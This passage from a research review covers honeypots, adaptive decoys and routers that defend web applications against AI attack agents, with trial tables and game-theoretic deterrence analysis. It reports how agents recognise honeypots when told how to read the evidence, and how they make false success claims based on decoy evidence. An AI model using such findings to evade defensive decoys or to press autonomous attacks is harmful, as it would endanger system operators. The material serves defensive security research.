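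The trial also exposed a new source of false alarms. Ghifiardi gave a legitimate AI agent the correct key, but in one run the agent fetched the debugging page, used the fake key it found there instead, and lost its access. Legitimate software that explores could bring back the base-rate problem that honeypots largely avoid. Suppose 1% of the AI agents visiting a service are attackers, and 95% of attackers and 5% of legitimate agents use a planted key. Only about 16% of the alarms would then be real. The 5% is invented, since one case is not enough to estimate a rate.

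False alarms do less damage if the response is narrow and temporary. Ghifiardi's service blocked only the client that had used the fake key, and only for 15 minutes. In a separate test with a standard honeypot program, the attacker was first refused a request within about 0.3 seconds of an alert, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

### Decoys that grow as the agent explores

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) left the real vulnerability in place, so any protection had to come from the decoy. The system advertises a fake maintenance login on a web application, which leads to an imitation computer. When the agent asks for a file, a small language model writes one to suit what the agent seems to be looking for. A second program records every invented fact so that later answers agree with earlier ones.

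The test used 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, a collection of web applications with real, publicly known flaws and an automatic check for successful attacks. Four models each had three attempts at every task, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. The table shows how many of the 15 applications each model broke into at least once. Cowrie is a widely used honeypot with scripted replies, and HoneyLLMd uses a language model to write its replies.

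| Attacker | No defence | 13 fixed decoys | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Total (of 60) | 29 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

The fixed decoys, which included misleading files and fake login details, made no difference. Agents ignored decoys that did not fit the vulnerability they currently suspected, and usually gave up on the others after a check or two. Half of all tool calls went to AgentSnare, and 648 of the agents' 724 claims of success were based on evidence from the decoy.

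Keeping a decoy's facts consistent seems to matter a great deal. In a further test, another attacker, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, broke into six of the 15 applications when they had no defence. It broke into four when a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the decoy's contents, and only one when the program that keeps the facts consistent was also running. A game that describes a decoy only by its location and apparent value would treat all these defences as much the same.

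The zero in the last column applies to agents with a limited number of tool calls. They kept sending some requests to the real application, which was still vulnerable, so an attacker with more tool calls might eventually exploit it.

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) found a much smaller effect with a decoy that also adapts its answers. They tested eight attack programs, each with two language models, on an application with one real weakness. The attackers succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and 38 of 48 with the decoy. Two programs running the same small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accounted for five of the eight prevented successes. Attackers using Claude models succeeded in 17 of 18 runs without the decoy and 16 of 18 with it. The weakness was evidently easy to exploit, so the agents could waste some time on the decoy and still succeed.

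### Moving the attacker to a copy

AgentSnare works only while the agent prefers the decoy. Roh and colleagues instead used deception to decide which visitors to remove from the real application. Before the attack, a language model reads the application's source code and plans fake pages, false login details and other lures. A router watches each visitor. Once a visitor touches a lure, or attacks a part of the application the plan marks as risky, the router sends all its later requests to an isolated copy.

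This resembles the system of Commey and colleagues, which redirects suspicious traffic to a honeypot. Roh and colleagues also measured one of the costs that Commey and colleagues had set by judgement. Planning took a median of $2.00 to $2.40 and 7 to 16 minutes per application, not counting the cost of running the copy.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with lures and copy | Attack worked only on the copy |
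|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The new tasks are the best test, because the researchers had developed the defence on the first 40. Nine of ARTEX's 40 tasks in the second row had no valid run with the defence, mostly because ARTEX had used a web tool that the rules excluded. Even so, the reduction is too large to be due to chance. The last column shows that ARTEX still found working exploits against the defence, but they hit the copy. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests.

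The study can't show whether deception was necessary, because it didn't test a router that simply blocked the same visitors at the same moment. Blocking would have protected the real application equally well at first. The argument for diverting attackers to a copy is that a blocked attacker knows it has been caught and can return from another address, while a diverted one may carry on. The study didn't test this, and its router never had to recognise an attacker that had changed its address.

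The evidence on false alarms is also thin. A program that imitated ordinary browsing went through 117 runs without the router sending it to the copy. But the program only followed links, and real users also log in, search and upload files. A false alarm would be serious because the router never moves anyone back from the copy.

### When the attacker knows what the evidence means

The agents in these trials were not specially trained to recognise honeypots, although Roh and colleagues told theirs to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that agents identified 97% of the honeypots in a test network when told how to interpret honeypot evidence, and 19% when not.

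The deterrence formula from the signalling games shows how much this could matter. Suppose, as before, that an attacker gains 10 from a real machine and loses 30 on a honeypot, and that both groups wrongly flag 0.7% of real machines. The number of honeypots needed per real machine is then

$$\frac{10}{30}\cdot\frac{0.993}{1-0.19}\approx 0.41\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{10}{30}\cdot\frac{0.993}{1-0.97}\approx 11$$

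The share of machines that must be honeypots rises from about 29% to about 92%. These figures are illustrative because the payoffs are invented and the detection rates come from a few well-known honeypots. With a loss of 0.5, which is more realistic for a cheap agent, the share would be 96% even at the lower detection rate. A defender facing such attackers should probably judge decoys by how well they detect and delay attacks, not by how well they deter them.

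The AgentSnare paper tested its system against the same deception-aware attack program, running on GPT-5.4. The program broke into three of the 15 applications without a defence and none with AgentSnare. That drop is weak evidence on its own, but the decoy also absorbed about 40% of the agent's tool calls, about the same share as with the ordinary GPT-5.4 attacker. The agent was more careful about what it reported, with 78% of its success claims resting on decoy evidence, compared with 97% for the ordinary attacker. The 97% detection rate therefore should not be applied to every decoy.

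Attackers can know that decoys may exist without knowing how to recognise them. In the Tularosa study, professionals who were warned about decoys made less progress, and almost none of them could tell which machines were fake.

### Agents that do not update like Bayesians

In the signalling games, a honeypot gives off evidence with a fixed probability, and the attacker knows what that evidence implies. Cordeiro and colleagues' results cast doubt on both assumptions, because agents in the two groups saw nearly the same evidence but interpreted it differently.

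Suppose 20% of machines are honeypots, and a clue appears on 97% of honeypots and 0.7% of real machines. An attacker who sees the clue and understands it should put the chance of a honeypot at 97%. One who sees it but thinks it means nothing stays at 20%. If attackers gain 10 by attacking a real machine and lose 30 by attacking a honeypot, the first attacker leaves and the second attacks.

A modeller can keep Bayes' rule by treating the attacker's knowledge as part of its type. In the illustration above, a network with between 29% and 92% honeypots would deter the uninformed type but not the informed one. Using two types is more realistic than assuming a single detection rate, but the defender then needs to know what proportion of attackers are informed. That proportion could change quickly, because people need training to recognise honeypots, whereas anyone can copy instructions into an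 agent.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used traces left on honeypots to identify which of 15 language models was behind an attack, with about 90% accuracy. This is a promising way to learn about one part of an attacker's type. But the same models appeared in both of Cordeiro and colleagues' groups, so a defender who knew the model still would not know whether to assume 19% or 97%.

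Some agents also fail to connect one piece of evidence with another. Roh and colleagues read ARTEX's reports from 120 tasks with lures. In 30 of these reports, ARTEX presented a planted secret as genuine, and in five of those 30 it also called another item a decoy. In one case, it called a leaked password a decoy but reported a secret key from the same file as real. A Bayesian who found one fake item in a file would become much more suspicious of the rest. The researchers did not reconstruct the order in which ARTEX found the items, so it may have accepted some planted secrets before it had reason to doubt them.

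This behaviour is closer to the Berk-Nash equilibrium that Hammar and colleagues studied, in which players learn only within the set of explanations they consider. An agent that never considers that a machine might be fake will explain away any amount of evidence that it is. Unlike in that model, rewriting an agent's instructions can completely change its set of explanations from one run to the next.

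### Agents and the equilibrium forecast

None of these experiments compared the agents' choices with a computed equilibrium, and no published study seems to have done so. The trials measure whether a defence works, so at most they are evidence about the theory's advice to defenders. That evidence is weak because none of the defences came from solving a game.

In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) model an agent with a limited budget that has to decide whether to continue with a machine it suspects is a honeypot or move on to another. They point out that earlier work often treats the ability to recognise deception as fixed. Because the defender in their model is passive, the model is a decision problem for the attacker, with no equilibrium between the two sides.

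*When AI Meets AI* (Li, 2026), a research proposal published by the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, describes a game of incomplete information between an AI attacker and an AI defender. Each side has a private type, such as a high, medium or low budget for the defender, and both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. For example, a defender who sees an attacker avoid a crude honeypot raises the probability that the attacker is advanced. Li plans to compute the equilibrium defence and compare it with traditional methods, using simulated data and real systems.

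The proposal reports no results and does not yet specify the payoffs. Its planned measures include the share of successful defences, the cost of the decoys and the response time. These would test whether the strategy helps the defender, but not whether attackers behave as the equilibrium predicts. The proposal also assumes Bayesian updating, which Li would have to check in the agents.

Researchers could test the forecast using the prediction from Pawlick and colleagues' game that the attack rate on real machines stays at 82% across a wide range of honeypot shares. With 1,000 independent runs at each share, they could measure the attack rate to within about 2.4 percentage points, a precision that would be very expensive with professional hackers. The defender would have to adapt as well, because if researchers fixed its behaviour at the equilibrium, the attacker would be indifferent between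 attacking some of the machines and leaving them alone, and a range of attack rates would be consistent with rational play.

The researchers would also need to confirm that the agents act on the payoffs in the game, since a model told that it loses 30 points for attacking a honeypot may not try to avoid that loss. They could check this first with simple choices that involve no opponent, such as whether to attack a machine with a stated 10% or 50% chance of being a honeypot. An agent that attacks in both cases is not maximising the payoffs it was given, so its choices in the full game would provide little evidence about the equilibrium.
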